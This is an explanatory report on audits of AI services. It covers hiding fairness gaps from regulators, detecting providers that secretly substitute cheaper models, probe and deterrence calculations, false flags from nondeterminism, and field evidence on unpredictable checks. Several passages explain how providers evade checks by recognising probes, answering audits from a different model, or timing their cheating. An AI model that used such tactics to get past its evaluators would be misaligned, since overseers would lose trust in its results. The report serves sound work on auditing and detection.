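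### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues tried the method on data about credit-card defaults, on COMPAS (American records used to predict reoffending) and on HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts for studying hate speech. They trained a model on each and calculated how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of its gap. In each case, the regulator audited half of the candidate set and the provider aimed for an 80 percent chance of passing. The figures in the table are for 50 known-answer probes with a *q* of 0.8.

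| Data and grouping | Changes if cases are known | Changes if cases are hidden | Detection if known | Detection if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The HateDay result is weak because the original gap was only 0.008 and the smaller language group made up 8 percent of the posts. The provider could therefore remove the gap by changing 26 answers out of 36,450. If the regulator had put 25 of its 50 probes in each language group, the detection formula would give about 16 percent instead of 2.8 percent.

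The apparent doubling of detection on the other data is due in large part to the set-up. In all seven combinations of data and grouping that Godinot and colleagues tried, the formula's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so no number of changed answers could satisfy it. They instead reported the number that would remove the whole gap. Because they had set the tolerance at half the gap, a provider had to hide half the gap if it knew the cases and all of it if it didn't. This difference in itself doubles the share of changed answers.

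A provider could stop making changes earlier. For COMPAS by race, the same bell-curve approximation suggests about 94 changes would give an 80 percent chance of passing. Fifty probes would then catch a change about 75 percent of the time, only modestly better than the 68 percent for known cases.

### Using a different model for the audit

Hiding the sample doesn't stop a provider from answering the whole candidate set with a fairer model than its customers get. The digest would prevent later changes to those answers, and the regulator would retrieve them correctly, but they wouldn't come from the model customers use. A provider could hide model substitution just as easily this way.

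The regulator therefore needs answers from the service that customers use. Godinot and colleagues suggest either collecting known answers there or paying people to label cases, but an honest provider's model can disagree with a correct label. Their COMPAS model for race was right 67 percent of the time, so an honest provider using it would match the true outcomes in five cases only 14 percent of the time. A single mismatch is evidence of tampering only if the known answer came from the provider's own model.

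True outcomes can still help if the regulator allows for ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the regulator collect a private set of labelled cases and flag a provider whose answers disagree with the labels more often than a good honest model's would. The labels must stay private because a provider that knows which answers the regulator would find plausible can always choose a set that looks both plausible and fair. The method also fails if the labels show no gap between the groups, because a provider that makes its answers fairer then also brings them closer to the labels.

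The experiments used employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points by applying standard techniques for making models fairer only to the audited answers. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount a provider could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, an easy task on which honest models make few errors. In the other three settings shown, providers could still hide some unfairness, because the regulator had to tolerate more ordinary errors and the provider could disguise its changes as errors.

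Comparing the audit with the public service avoids this problem. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) show how to do this when the two sources don't match exactly, as when an audit interface states an applicant's gender but the public form gives only a name. In a simulation with an income-prediction model, they guessed gender from first names with 94.2 percent accuracy. They report detecting manipulation 70 percent of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, but this figure is hard to interpret because their formula gives almost certain detection with the same inputs. They stress that the regulator must estimate the rate of innocent mismatches from outside data, because a provider could inflate the estimate to hide its manipulation.

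The comparison works only if the provider doesn't recognise the regulator on the public service, so the regulator again has to disguise its requests. The regulator also can't simply submit a few invented loan applications as a customer and add them to the candidate set later, because the provider would find the duplicates in its logs.

A regulator can avoid this by building the candidate set entirely from past customers' applications and asking some of those customers for their decision letters. All 2,000 cases will then appear in the logs, and the provider won't know which letters the regulator has. The regulator needs the customers' consent and has to allow for legitimate changes to the model since the letters went out.

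### Changes after the audit

A provider can also pass an audit honestly and then change its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could add while still giving the same answers on the audited cases. Suppose a provider approves half the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000. It could favour one group by approving its 500 rejected applicants and rejecting the other group's 500 approved applicants. Even if the regulator chooses its 400 audit cases as well as possible, the provider can still change 600 of those decisions, enough to create a gap of 0.6 between the groups' approval rates.

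This calculation assumes that the provider can change any individual answer at will. Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models, whose answers can't be changed as freely, and found less room for manipulation, although larger audits still didn't eliminate it.

Hiding the audited cases gives some protection here too. A provider that doesn't know which 400 answers the regulator holds can avoid contradicting them only by keeping all 2,000 unchanged. It can still change its answers to everyone outside the candidate set, so the regulator has to keep checking the public service. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) argues that regulators should have more than question-and-answer access to models, or explore requiring certificates that are easy to check. A certificate would have to cover customers' answers as well as the regulator's to show that both came from the same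 model.

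## How many checks are enough

All of these defences check only a sample of a provider's work, so the evaluator has to decide how large the sample should be. It can take hundreds of checks to show that a particular provider cheats, but far fewer to make cheating unprofitable, as long as the provider has a lot to lose and the checks rarely flag honest providers as cheats.

### The chance of at least one detection

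Suppose a provider cheats on a share *c* of ordinary jobs, recognises a share *r* of probes and answers those honestly. A single probe exposes it only if the provider fails to recognise the probe, cheats on it, and leaves an answer that the check identifies as dishonest. The chance of all three is *c*(1 − *r*)*d*, so the chance that *n* independent probes expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − *c*(1 − *r*)*d*)^*n*

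The table gives the number of probes needed for a 95 percent chance of detection when *d* is 0.9.

| Recognition rate | Cheats on 40% of jobs | Cheats on 10% | Cheats on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 32 | 332 |
| 20% | 9 | 41 | 415 |
| 50% | 16 | 66 | 665 |
| 90% | 82 | 332 | 3,328 |

The first row also applies to jobs chosen after delivery. For the other rows, the evaluator needs an estimate of *r*, which it can get by trying to detect its own probes.

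When the share of jobs cheated on is small, the number of probes needed is about 3 divided by *c*(1 − *r*)*d*. Halving that share therefore doubles the number of probes, while increasing the chance of detection takes fairly few extra probes. In the 41-probe case, raising it from 95 to 99 percent takes only 21 more. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in their test with random digits and strings.

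The formula fails when probes succeed or fail together. Suppose the evaluator builds all 332 probes from one template, and the provider has a 90 percent chance of having learned the template and recognising every probe, and a 10 percent chance of recognising none. The average recognition rate is still 90 percent, but the chance of detection can't exceed 10 percent, however many probes the evaluator uses.

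Cheating can also cluster. For example, a provider that uses the small model only during the evening rush will pass any number of probes sent in the morning. A check may also miss some kinds of cheating however often it is repeated, such as the use of a substitute whose answers it can't distinguish from the advertised model's. Evaluators should therefore vary the templates, accounts, hours and kinds of test before they increase the number of probes.

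### When one failed check is not enough

The formula treats a single failed check as proof of dishonesty, but honest providers sometimes fail checks too. The false-flag rate, *f*, is the probability that an honest job fails a check. If *f* is 0.5 percent, an honest provider that faces 332 checks has an 81 percent chance of failing at least one.

The evaluator should instead decide in advance how many failures count as detection. Zhang and colleagues use the smallest number that an honest provider would reach with a probability no higher than a chosen limit. With 332 checks, an *f* of 0.5 percent and a limit of 5 percent, that number is five. The provider that cheats on a tenth of its jobs and recognises 90 percent of probes would then reach five failures only about half the time. To get back to a 95 percent chance of detection, the evaluator would need about 1,200 probes, almost four times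 the number given by the simple formula.

### Making cheating unprofitable

An evaluator doesn't have to catch every cheat if the ones it catches lose enough. Cheating on a job doesn't pay, on average, when

*p* × *d* × *L* ≥ *g*

Here *p* is the audit rate, *L* is what the provider loses when a check exposes it, and *g* is what it gains by cheating on one job. In the running example, *g* is 0.8 cents. If the gateway checks one delivered job in a thousand and *d* is 0.9, *L* must be at least 8.89 dollars. Refusing to pay for the bad job would cost the provider only a cent or two, far too little, but losing a week's income would be more than enough. If the gateway uses live probes, only those the provider fails to recognise can expose its cheating. If it recognises 90 percent of them, *L* must be about ten times as large.

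In the Open Inference Market, Lin and Zhang take this loss from the worker's own earnings. The network holds each payment for a window of *W* days, and a worker that fails an audit forfeits everything it is still owed. Let the pay for each job be 1. A worker that does *λ* jobs a day then has *λW* at stake once the first window has passed, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *g* / (*dλW*)

Multiplying both sides by *λ* gives the number of replays per worker per day, which must be at least *g*/(*dW*). The number of jobs drops out because a busier worker also has more to lose. Lin and Zhang set *g* at 1, arguing that cheating can't save more than the pay as long as honest work is profitable. With a *d* of 0.9, a seven-day window and a safety factor of 2, the network needs about 0.32 replays per worker per day, or roughly one every three days. Without the safety factor, it would check one job in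 1,260 for a worker that does 200 a day, and one in 126,000 for a worker that does 20,000.

A new worker has almost nothing to lose, so the network must check it much more heavily. Under the same example values, the network always replays the first two jobs, then replays the tenth about 22 percent of the time and the hundredth 2 percent of the time. A replay misses one cheat in ten, so even with the first jobs always replayed, the worker also has to deposit a ninth of one job's pay before it starts. A worker that does 200 jobs a day has about 16 of them replayed before its first window fills, and one that does 20,000 has about 26. A worker expelled for cheating can return under a new name, but it has to start this process again.

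The gain can exceed the pay if a worker profits in some other way, such as by selling what customers wrote, so Lin and Zhang limit the jobs that outside workers receive. They also assume that auditors don't collude with workers, that the network withholds the money, and that each verdict arrives before its payment leaves the window.

That last assumption is too weak, because their proof treats a worker as caught as soon as it cheats on a job that will fail an audit. At the example rates, a worker that cheats on everything produces such a job after 3.5 days on average. If the verdict takes another four days, the worker will have gained 7.5 days' pay by cheating and will forfeit only seven. The selection is also public, so the worker can see that it is about to lose everything and has no reason to work honestly in the meantime. With these values, verdicts need to arrive within 3.5 days.

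### Why a longer window cannot rescue a poor judge

The same forfeiture threatens honest workers. An honest worker fails an audit by mistake on a share *pf* of its jobs and loses *λW* each time. Suppose it will tolerate losing a share *t* of its income this way. The network then needs an audit rate that satisfies both conditions:

*g* / (*dλW*) ≤ *p* ≤ *t* / (*fλW*)

The amount at stake, *λW*, appears on both sides and cancels, so a suitable audit rate exists only if

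*f* / *d* ≤ *t* / *g*

With a *t* of 1 percent, a *g* of 1 and a *d* of 0.9, the false-flag rate can be at most 0.9 percent. At a false-flag rate of 0.1 percent, the highest acceptable audit rate is nine times the lowest. At 1 percent, no audit rate works. Lin and Zhang leave the safety factor of 2 out of this condition, but including it halves the limit to 0.45 percent.

A longer window increases the penalty and lets the network check less often, but it doesn't reduce the share of income an honest worker loses to mistaken failures. Suppose *f* is 2 percent and the network audits at the lowest rate that deters cheating, without a safety factor. With a seven-day window, an honest worker fails by mistake about once every 315 days and loses seven days' pay, or 2.2 percent of its income. With a 14-day window, it fails half as often but loses twice as much each time, so the loss is still 2.2 percent.

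A smaller penalty would harm honest workers less, but it may not deter repeated cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies networks where providers deposit money and lose part of it for each failed check. If every failure costs a fifth of what remains, a deposit of 100 loses 20, then 16, then 12.80. The penalty shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same, so a deposit just large enough to deter the first cheat won't deter later ones.

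Shang and colleagues show that the deposit must be larger than the simple condition requires, by a factor of at least

1 + *δpα* / (1 − *δ*)

where *α* is the share of the deposit lost per failure and *δ* is the chance that the provider stays for another day. With an audit rate of 1 percent, an *α* of 20 percent and a *δ* of 0.95, this adds only about 4 percent. They estimate that cheating would raise a provider's profit by 1.5 to 8 percent in three existing designs that pass the simple test. However, they use values of *δ* between 0.92 and 0.98, while the daily exit rates they report imply about 0.985 to 0.995. At 0.99, the extra deposit in the same example would be about 20 percent.

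Taking the whole deposit at the first failure closes this gap, but it also ruins an honest provider after one mistake. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking suspicious providers more often, taking a larger share from those with a bad record, and keeping deposits at risk for a while after a provider asks to leave. In a simulation with a basic penalty of 20 percent, cheating and then leaving no longer paid, but steady cheating still gained about 3 percent. Raising the basic penalty to 30 percent eliminated that gain.

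### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024) use game theory in *Proof of Sampling* to reach a similar condition. They start from a weakness in networks that rely on volunteers to challenge bad results. If everyone is honest, checking earns nothing, so nobody checks and cheating becomes profitable. The result is an equilibrium in which some providers cheat, some volunteers check, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In their example, about 1 percent of jobs are frauds that nobody detects.

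Their protocol decides at random when to check, instead of leaving it to volunteers. A randomly chosen worker answers the request, and with probability *p* the protocol asks a second worker to do the same job. If the answers match, both workers get paid. If they differ, the rest of the network votes on who was wrong, and that worker pays a penalty. Honesty is the only equilibrium, according to Zhang and Wang, if

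*p* > *C* / ((1 − *v*)(*R* + *S*))

*C* is the cost of running the model, *R* is the pay, *S* is the penalty, and *v* is the share of the network's workers that the cheat controls. This is the deterrence condition again, with *C* as the gain and *R* + *S* as the loss. The detection rate is 1 − *v* because a cheat escapes only if it also controls the second worker. If *v* is 10 percent, *R* is 1.2 times *C* and *S* is 150 times *C*, the protocol must repeat at least 0.735 percent of jobs. The Open Inference Market can check a busy worker far less often because it puts thousands of payments at stake, compared with 126 in this example.

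The argument depends on some demanding assumptions, including that two workers' answers match only if both are honest or they are colluding. But the protocol gives both workers the same random seed, so two workers who had never been in contact would produce identical answers if each substituted the same popular small model. If most of the network did this, an honest worker's answer would look wrong.

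Zhang and Wang also assume that the network never penalises an honest worker. They would achieve this by running models with arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, which most inference services don't use. If one honest job in a hundred failed to match and the vote didn't correct the mistake, penalties would take almost 6 percent of an honest worker's profit in their example. Their *f* therefore has to be close to zero, as in Lin and Zhang's market.

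### Why honest providers fail checks

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server changes the order depending on how many requests it processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software and got 80 different replies, even though it always took the model's most likely next word. Honest providers would therefore often fail a check that required an exact match.

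Karvonen and colleagues use a more tolerant comparison. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, and the checker runs the provider's finished reply through its own copy of the model. For each token, it measures how far the provider's choice scored below the token its own copy would have chosen. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, and the gap is usually small for the rest. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from a pool of honest machines. With about 300 tokens, this almost perfectly separated the full model from a version with weights stored at 4-bit precision, a common way to save money.

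The honest machines chosen for the pool affect what the check can detect. When Karvonen and colleagues included two types of graphics card, the honest scores for one model spread out so much that a small change in sampling temperature became hard to detect. With only one type in the pool, the check would have been more sensitive, but it might also have flagged honest providers that used the other type.

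Lin and Zhang offer little evidence about *f*. On BeeNet, 16 requests with randomness turned off gave identical replies within each of the two models they tried, but every reply came from the same type of graphics card. Even if these had been 16 successful audits, they would be consistent with a false-flag rate as high as 17 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that *f* is below 0.9 percent would take 332 audits of honest jobs with no false flags.

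Differences in how providers set up their services can change scores by much more than rounding errors do. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes running several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. GLM-4.6 scored about 80 percent at the best of 15 providers and below 40 percent at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

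Epoch AI traced low scores to rate limits, empty or cut-off replies, and limits on reply length that were lower than advertised. With another model, an intermediary failed to pass one provider the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI also counted requests that kept returning errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published benchmarks. Customers of the worst providers were getting poor service, but a low score doesn't show that anyone had switched models.

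More recent measurements support this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the strictest length limits scored at most half as much as its own copy of the model on one set of hard questions, but most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched its copy. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 12.5 percentage points on a mathematics test among 19 commercial endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, and attributed the gap to faster versions running at lower precision.

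Providers can often fix such faults once they know about them. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that scores for gpt-oss-120B ranged from 80 to 93.3 percent across providers, and that Groq and Azure had both since improved to 93.3. If a gateway had confiscated their earnings after the first test, it would have punished them for what were probably configuration errors.

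A more sensitive test can make this problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that sold the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, a result they attribute to real differences in precision and low-level software. The test worked as designed, but an evaluator that treated every difference as fraud would have found fraud in almost every pair. An evaluator therefore has to decide before testing which differences the provider's terms allow.

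### Judging an endpoint by many replies

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to separate substitution from these permitted differences. They score each reply by how unlikely its words are under a trusted copy of the advertised model. An honest provider's settings, such as temperature, tend to shift all the scores together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few replies with unusually high scores. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected.

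Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, default instructions and penalties for repeating words. They set the threshold for failure high enough that no configuration would fail more than about 5 percent of the time. They then tested 26 endpoints that they had classified as honest from the providers' documentation and a short check of each endpoint's settings.

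The table shows the highest false-alarm rate among these endpoints and the test's power, which is the chance that it flags an endpoint that uses a substitute model for 10 percent of replies. The substitutes are an older version of Qwen and a cheaper relative of Gemma. Short replies had at most 30 tokens. Long replies used the provider's default settings and had up to 400 tokens.

| Model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate, 200 requests | Power, 100 requests | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
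|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 3.5% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | 0.2% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | 0.3% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | 6.9% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on a graphics card. Across all the substitutes tested, the test detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst on long replies from the same older Qwen model served by the developer's own platform. It detected this substitute at most 7 percent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted, and extra probes can't fix this kind of blind spot.

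Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank-based uniformity test, which is easy to disguise. When they calibrated it to tolerate the same honest configurations, it never detected a 10 percent substitution from 200 short replies. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival test, but it shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it must allow for honest variation.

The false-alarm rates also depend on the evaluator knowing how honest providers set up their services. If the test's list of honest configurations had left out word penalties, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27 percent of the time on short replies. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones. Mei and colleagues left this provider out of the 26, so the table doesn't count those flags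 as false alarms.

These rates are not directly comparable with the market's limit on *f*/*d*. Lin and Zhang's condition applies to a judge that examines one job, whereas API-TAIL produces one verdict on an endpoint from a whole batch of replies. If the network confiscated earnings based on such verdicts, the condition would change. A provider that cheats on a tenth of its jobs gains only a tenth as much as it would by cheating on all of them, so *f*/*d* could be as high as 10 percent, instead of 1 percent, in audits aimed only at this partial cheating.

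By that standard, both Gemma rows and the row for long Qwen replies pass at 200 requests, while the row for short Qwen replies narrowly fails, at 10.6 percent. But the network also has to deter providers that cheat on every job, and even a test with nearly 100 percent power against them would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent or less. The worst endpoints in two of the four rows exceed that rate, so a single API-TAIL verdict justifies investigating a provider but not confiscating its earnings.

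### From suspicion to penalty

An evaluator should treat the first failed test only as grounds for suspicion. An evaluator who tests 78 endpoints every week with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will flag about four honest ones each time. After a first failure, the evaluator can check the provider more often without accusing it of anything.

The evaluator should then retest each flagged provider with fresh probes and a threshold fixed in advance. The first batch shouldn't count towards the second result, since the evaluator is retesting the provider only because that batch looked bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers cheat, and the first test flags 70 percent of the cheats and 3.5 percent of the honest providers. It flags 35 cheats and about 33 honest providers, so almost half the suspects are innocent. If a larger second test catches 90 percent of those 35 cheats with the same false-alarm rate,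 about 32 cheats and one honest provider remain flagged.

A second test helps only when the false alarms are due to chance. A provider that adds its own instructions would fail both tests for the same reason. A person therefore needs to look for an innocent cause, such as cut-off replies, rate limits, missing settings or a software update halfway through the test. The evaluator can ask the provider how it runs the model, reproduce that configuration on its own copy and see whether the suspicious result goes away. Artificial Analysis also dates its results and reruns tests when a provider asks, which lets providers show they have fixed a fault.

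If the innocent explanation holds up, the evaluator should correct the provider's listing or ask it to repair the service. Penalties such as confiscated earnings should apply only if both the repeat test and the review still indicate substitution, and the provider should still be able to appeal.

The extra steps also change the deterrence calculation, because *d* and *f* now have to describe the whole procedure. If the repeat test and the review reduce *d* from 0.9 to 0.6, the Open Inference Market needs 0.48 replays per worker per day instead of 0.32. If they also reduce *f* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the market has a wide range of workable audit rates, where before it had none. The review will often take longer than 3.5 days, so the network should stop sending the worker new jobs and hold its unpaid earnings until the review is decided.

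## Do unpredictable checks change behaviour?

An evaluator that uses unpredictable checks relies on providers to respond by behaving well all the time. Economic theory suggests they will do this only if the penalty is large enough relative to the burden of honest work. Field studies of drivers, cities and schools broadly support this, although none involved AI providers.

### When announcing the test works better

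In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks whether a school should tell its pupils what an exam will cover. His answer depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers two of them, and a pupil gains 10 points for knowing a topic that comes up. If the school announces the two topics, the pupil will learn each one that takes less than 10 points' worth of effort and ignore the other eight. If the school keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of coming up, so learning it is worth only 2 points on average.

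| Effort needed per topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 10 |
| 5 points | 2 | 0 |
| 12 points | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the exact requirements secret works very well for pupils who learn easily but fails completely for those who find learning harder. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the requirements to the second group.

The same reasoning applies to a gateway whose penalties are too weak to satisfy the deterrence condition. Suppose it checks one job in a thousand, a check detects substitution 90 percent of the time, and the provider loses 4 dollars when caught. Cheating costs the provider an average of 0.36 cents per job and saves it 0.8 cents, so it will cheat on every job. If the gateway announces that it will use all its checks on medical questions, which make up a fifth of the jobs, the expected cost of cheating on them rises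 to 1.8 cents. The provider will answer them honestly, while other customers get the small model, as they would have anyway. A larger penalty would protect everyone, but a gateway with no deposits or withheld pay to confiscate may not be able to impose one.

A gateway can also concentrate its checks into short periods. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random bursts of intense surveillance. The gateway could pick one day in five at random, announce it that morning and check five jobs in a thousand until midnight. If it didn't announce the day, the provider would respond only to the average rate, which is still one in a thousand.

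### Workers who cannot predict what will earn more

Keeping people uncertain about what will count can also stop them from neglecting part of their work. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. They contrast this with American law schools, which knew the formula behind an influential ranking. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their students' median test score.

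Ederer and colleagues model a worker with two tasks. The employer wants both done, but only the worker knows which one he finds easier. If both pay the same, he does only the easier one. The employer can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which that is. Letting the worker choose between two contracts, each paying more for a different task, doesn't help either, because he would pick the one that pays more for the task he already prefers. They prove that no menu of simple, transparent contracts gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

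One proposal is to set the rates of pay at random. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. After he finishes, a coin toss determines which task pays 30 dollars an hour and which pays 10. If he spends all ten hours on one task, he earns either 300 dollars or 100. If he spends five on each, he earns 200 however the coin lands. Both choices average 200 dollars, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to split his time.

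The drawback is that the worker bears extra risk and must be paid for it. For any coin-toss scheme, some transparent contract produces the same total effort with less risk to the worker. A transparent contract is therefore better if the employer cares little which task gets done, if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if the worker isn't very averse to risk. The coin toss does better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure output accurately. Ederer and colleagues consider only pay that rises in proportion to output. They acknowledge that a more complicated transparent contract could create the same incentives for less money, but argue that workers would find it hard to understand.

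A company that answers a million requests a day has little reason to hedge, because its gains and losses from individual checks average out. Random checks can still deter it, since the deterrence condition assumes only that the company cares about its average profit. Risk matters more to a small worker on an open network. If one mistaken failure can wipe out a week's income, an honest worker may demand higher pay or leave, even if such failures cost it only 1 percent of its income on average.

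### Random benchmarks for model developers

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning to AI developers. In their model, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to work on anything else.

The evaluator can instead keep its collection private, draw one task at random and publish the model's score on that task. A developer that doesn't know what is in the collection will train for everything it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that, compared with the best possible model, society loses at most

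4*B* × TV

*B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance between how much each task matters to society and how likely the developer thinks that task is to come up. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two across all tasks.

Suppose four tasks matter equally, at 25 percent each, but the developer expects them with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of weights is then 0.2. If scores run from 0 to 100, the loss is at most 80 points. A tighter calculation lowers this limit to 40, which is still too loose to predict what would happen. If the developer's expectations match society's priorities, TV is zero and the developer will train the best possible model.

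The result depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test. For example, an evaluator with no test of legal reasoning in Swahili can encourage a developer to work on that skill only if the developer thinks such a test might exist. A developer that knows what the evaluator can test will ignore everything else, however randomly the evaluator draws its tasks.

Repeated testing gradually corrects the developer's overestimate. It also makes the evaluator trade precise scores against keeping the tasks secret. Suppose 400 tasks matter, and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging four tasks per round gives a standard error of about 10 points, too large to separate close rivals. Averaging 25 tasks reduces it to about 4 points, but after ten rounds the developer will have seen 250 draws instead of 40.

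Truong and colleagues assume that after *m* draws from *N* tasks, the developer gives what it has seen a weight of *m*/(*m* + *N*) and gives its original belief the rest. After ten rounds, the weight on what it has seen is 9 percent with four tasks per round and 38 percent with 25. The maximum loss is 4*B* times this weight. With 25 tasks per round, this maximum exceeds 100 points by the sixth round, so the theorem provides no guarantee from then on.

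The evaluator can counter this by continually finding neglected tasks, for instance from users' complaints, and adding them to its collection. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round,

*k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*)

where *ρ* is the share of the test's make-up that the evaluator corrects each round and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, with a *ρ* of 10 percent, the formula gives 1.3 tasks. No leaderboard could work with so few. The formula adds the variance of the score directly to the loss from poor training, and because variance is a squared quantity, an error of 20 points counts as only 0.04. An evaluator that needs to rank models would have to give precision much more weight.

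They tested the theory on data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions, then simulated a game with 400 tasks. The evaluator knew of only four skills, which left it with 90 tasks, and the developer had a limited budget to divide among all eight. When the developer knew all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks, random testing brought its model close to the best for society. Publishing tasks never had this effect, however many the evaluator published, because none of the evaluator's tasks involved the other four skills.

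In a repeated version with 200 rounds, the developer's training drifted further from society's priorities when the evaluator never corrected its tests, and it drifted faster when more tasks were drawn per round. With corrections, the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and rarely update them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate. They note that HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, so corrections may be slow in practice.

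The skills in this test came from real data, but the developer was simulated and its beliefs were assumed. The model also leaves out special-casing. A developer must decide what to train before it sees the test, but a provider can read each request before choosing which model answers it.

### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

The best field evidence comes from a campaign against drink-driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial, run with the police, that randomised where and how often officers stopped drivers. In the trial, 147 police stations held checkpoints and 76 served as controls, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood*. Enforcement had been almost non-existent before. Surveyors saw only seven checkpoints in 925 visits to the control stations' areas.

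Each station's chief chose the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint on the best road, on the same day of the week where possible. Others held theirs on random days and moved them among the three roads. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months.

At stations with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 35 percent (*p* < 0.003) and night-time deaths by 36 percent (*p* < 0.08) during the campaign and the 90 days after it. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two approaches was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

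The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The paper's abstract attributes reductions of 17 and 25 percent to rotating checkpoints, but the main text gives those figures as the average for all stations with checkpoints. The trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, reports 29 and 30 percent for rotating checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents and deaths in all three versions.

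Records from the checkpoints suggest that drivers learned to avoid the fixed ones. When officers held checkpoints more often, they caught fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed locations but not at rotating ones. Traffic on checked roads also fell by more than drunk drivers alone could explain, so other drivers were probably avoiding the police too.

In the week after the campaign, police held one last checkpoint on each area's second-best road. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did. Stations that had checked only the best road caught 32 percent fewer, although Banerjee and colleagues estimate that this effect lasted only 39 days. They suggest that drivers who had met police on one road suspected that the other might be risky too. Only 109 stations carried out this last check, though the researchers found no sign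 that the type of campaign affected which ones did.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, because the rotating checkpoints were harder to predict and also covered three roads. A third group of stations that rotated their checkpoints on a published timetable would have separated the two effects. Drivers could also have told one another where the police were, but the number of drivers caught did not fall sharply in the three days after a checkpoint.

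Banerjee and colleagues then simulated other campaigns using a model of how drivers learn. Given what Rajasthan's drivers believed at the start, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had known the campaign's intensity and length in advance, the best one would have lasted 20 days, with 90 percent of checkpoints on the most popular road. Spreading checks widely was therefore useful partly because drivers began with mistaken beliefs.

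### Checks on a known schedule

People who know exactly when a check will happen may improve their behaviour only for that check. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure air pollution only once every six days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare air quality in the same areas on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days because polluters briefly cut emissions when the monitors were running.

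Weekly patterns are unlikely to explain the gap, since a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. The gap was widest in high-pollution periods, when a city was most at risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

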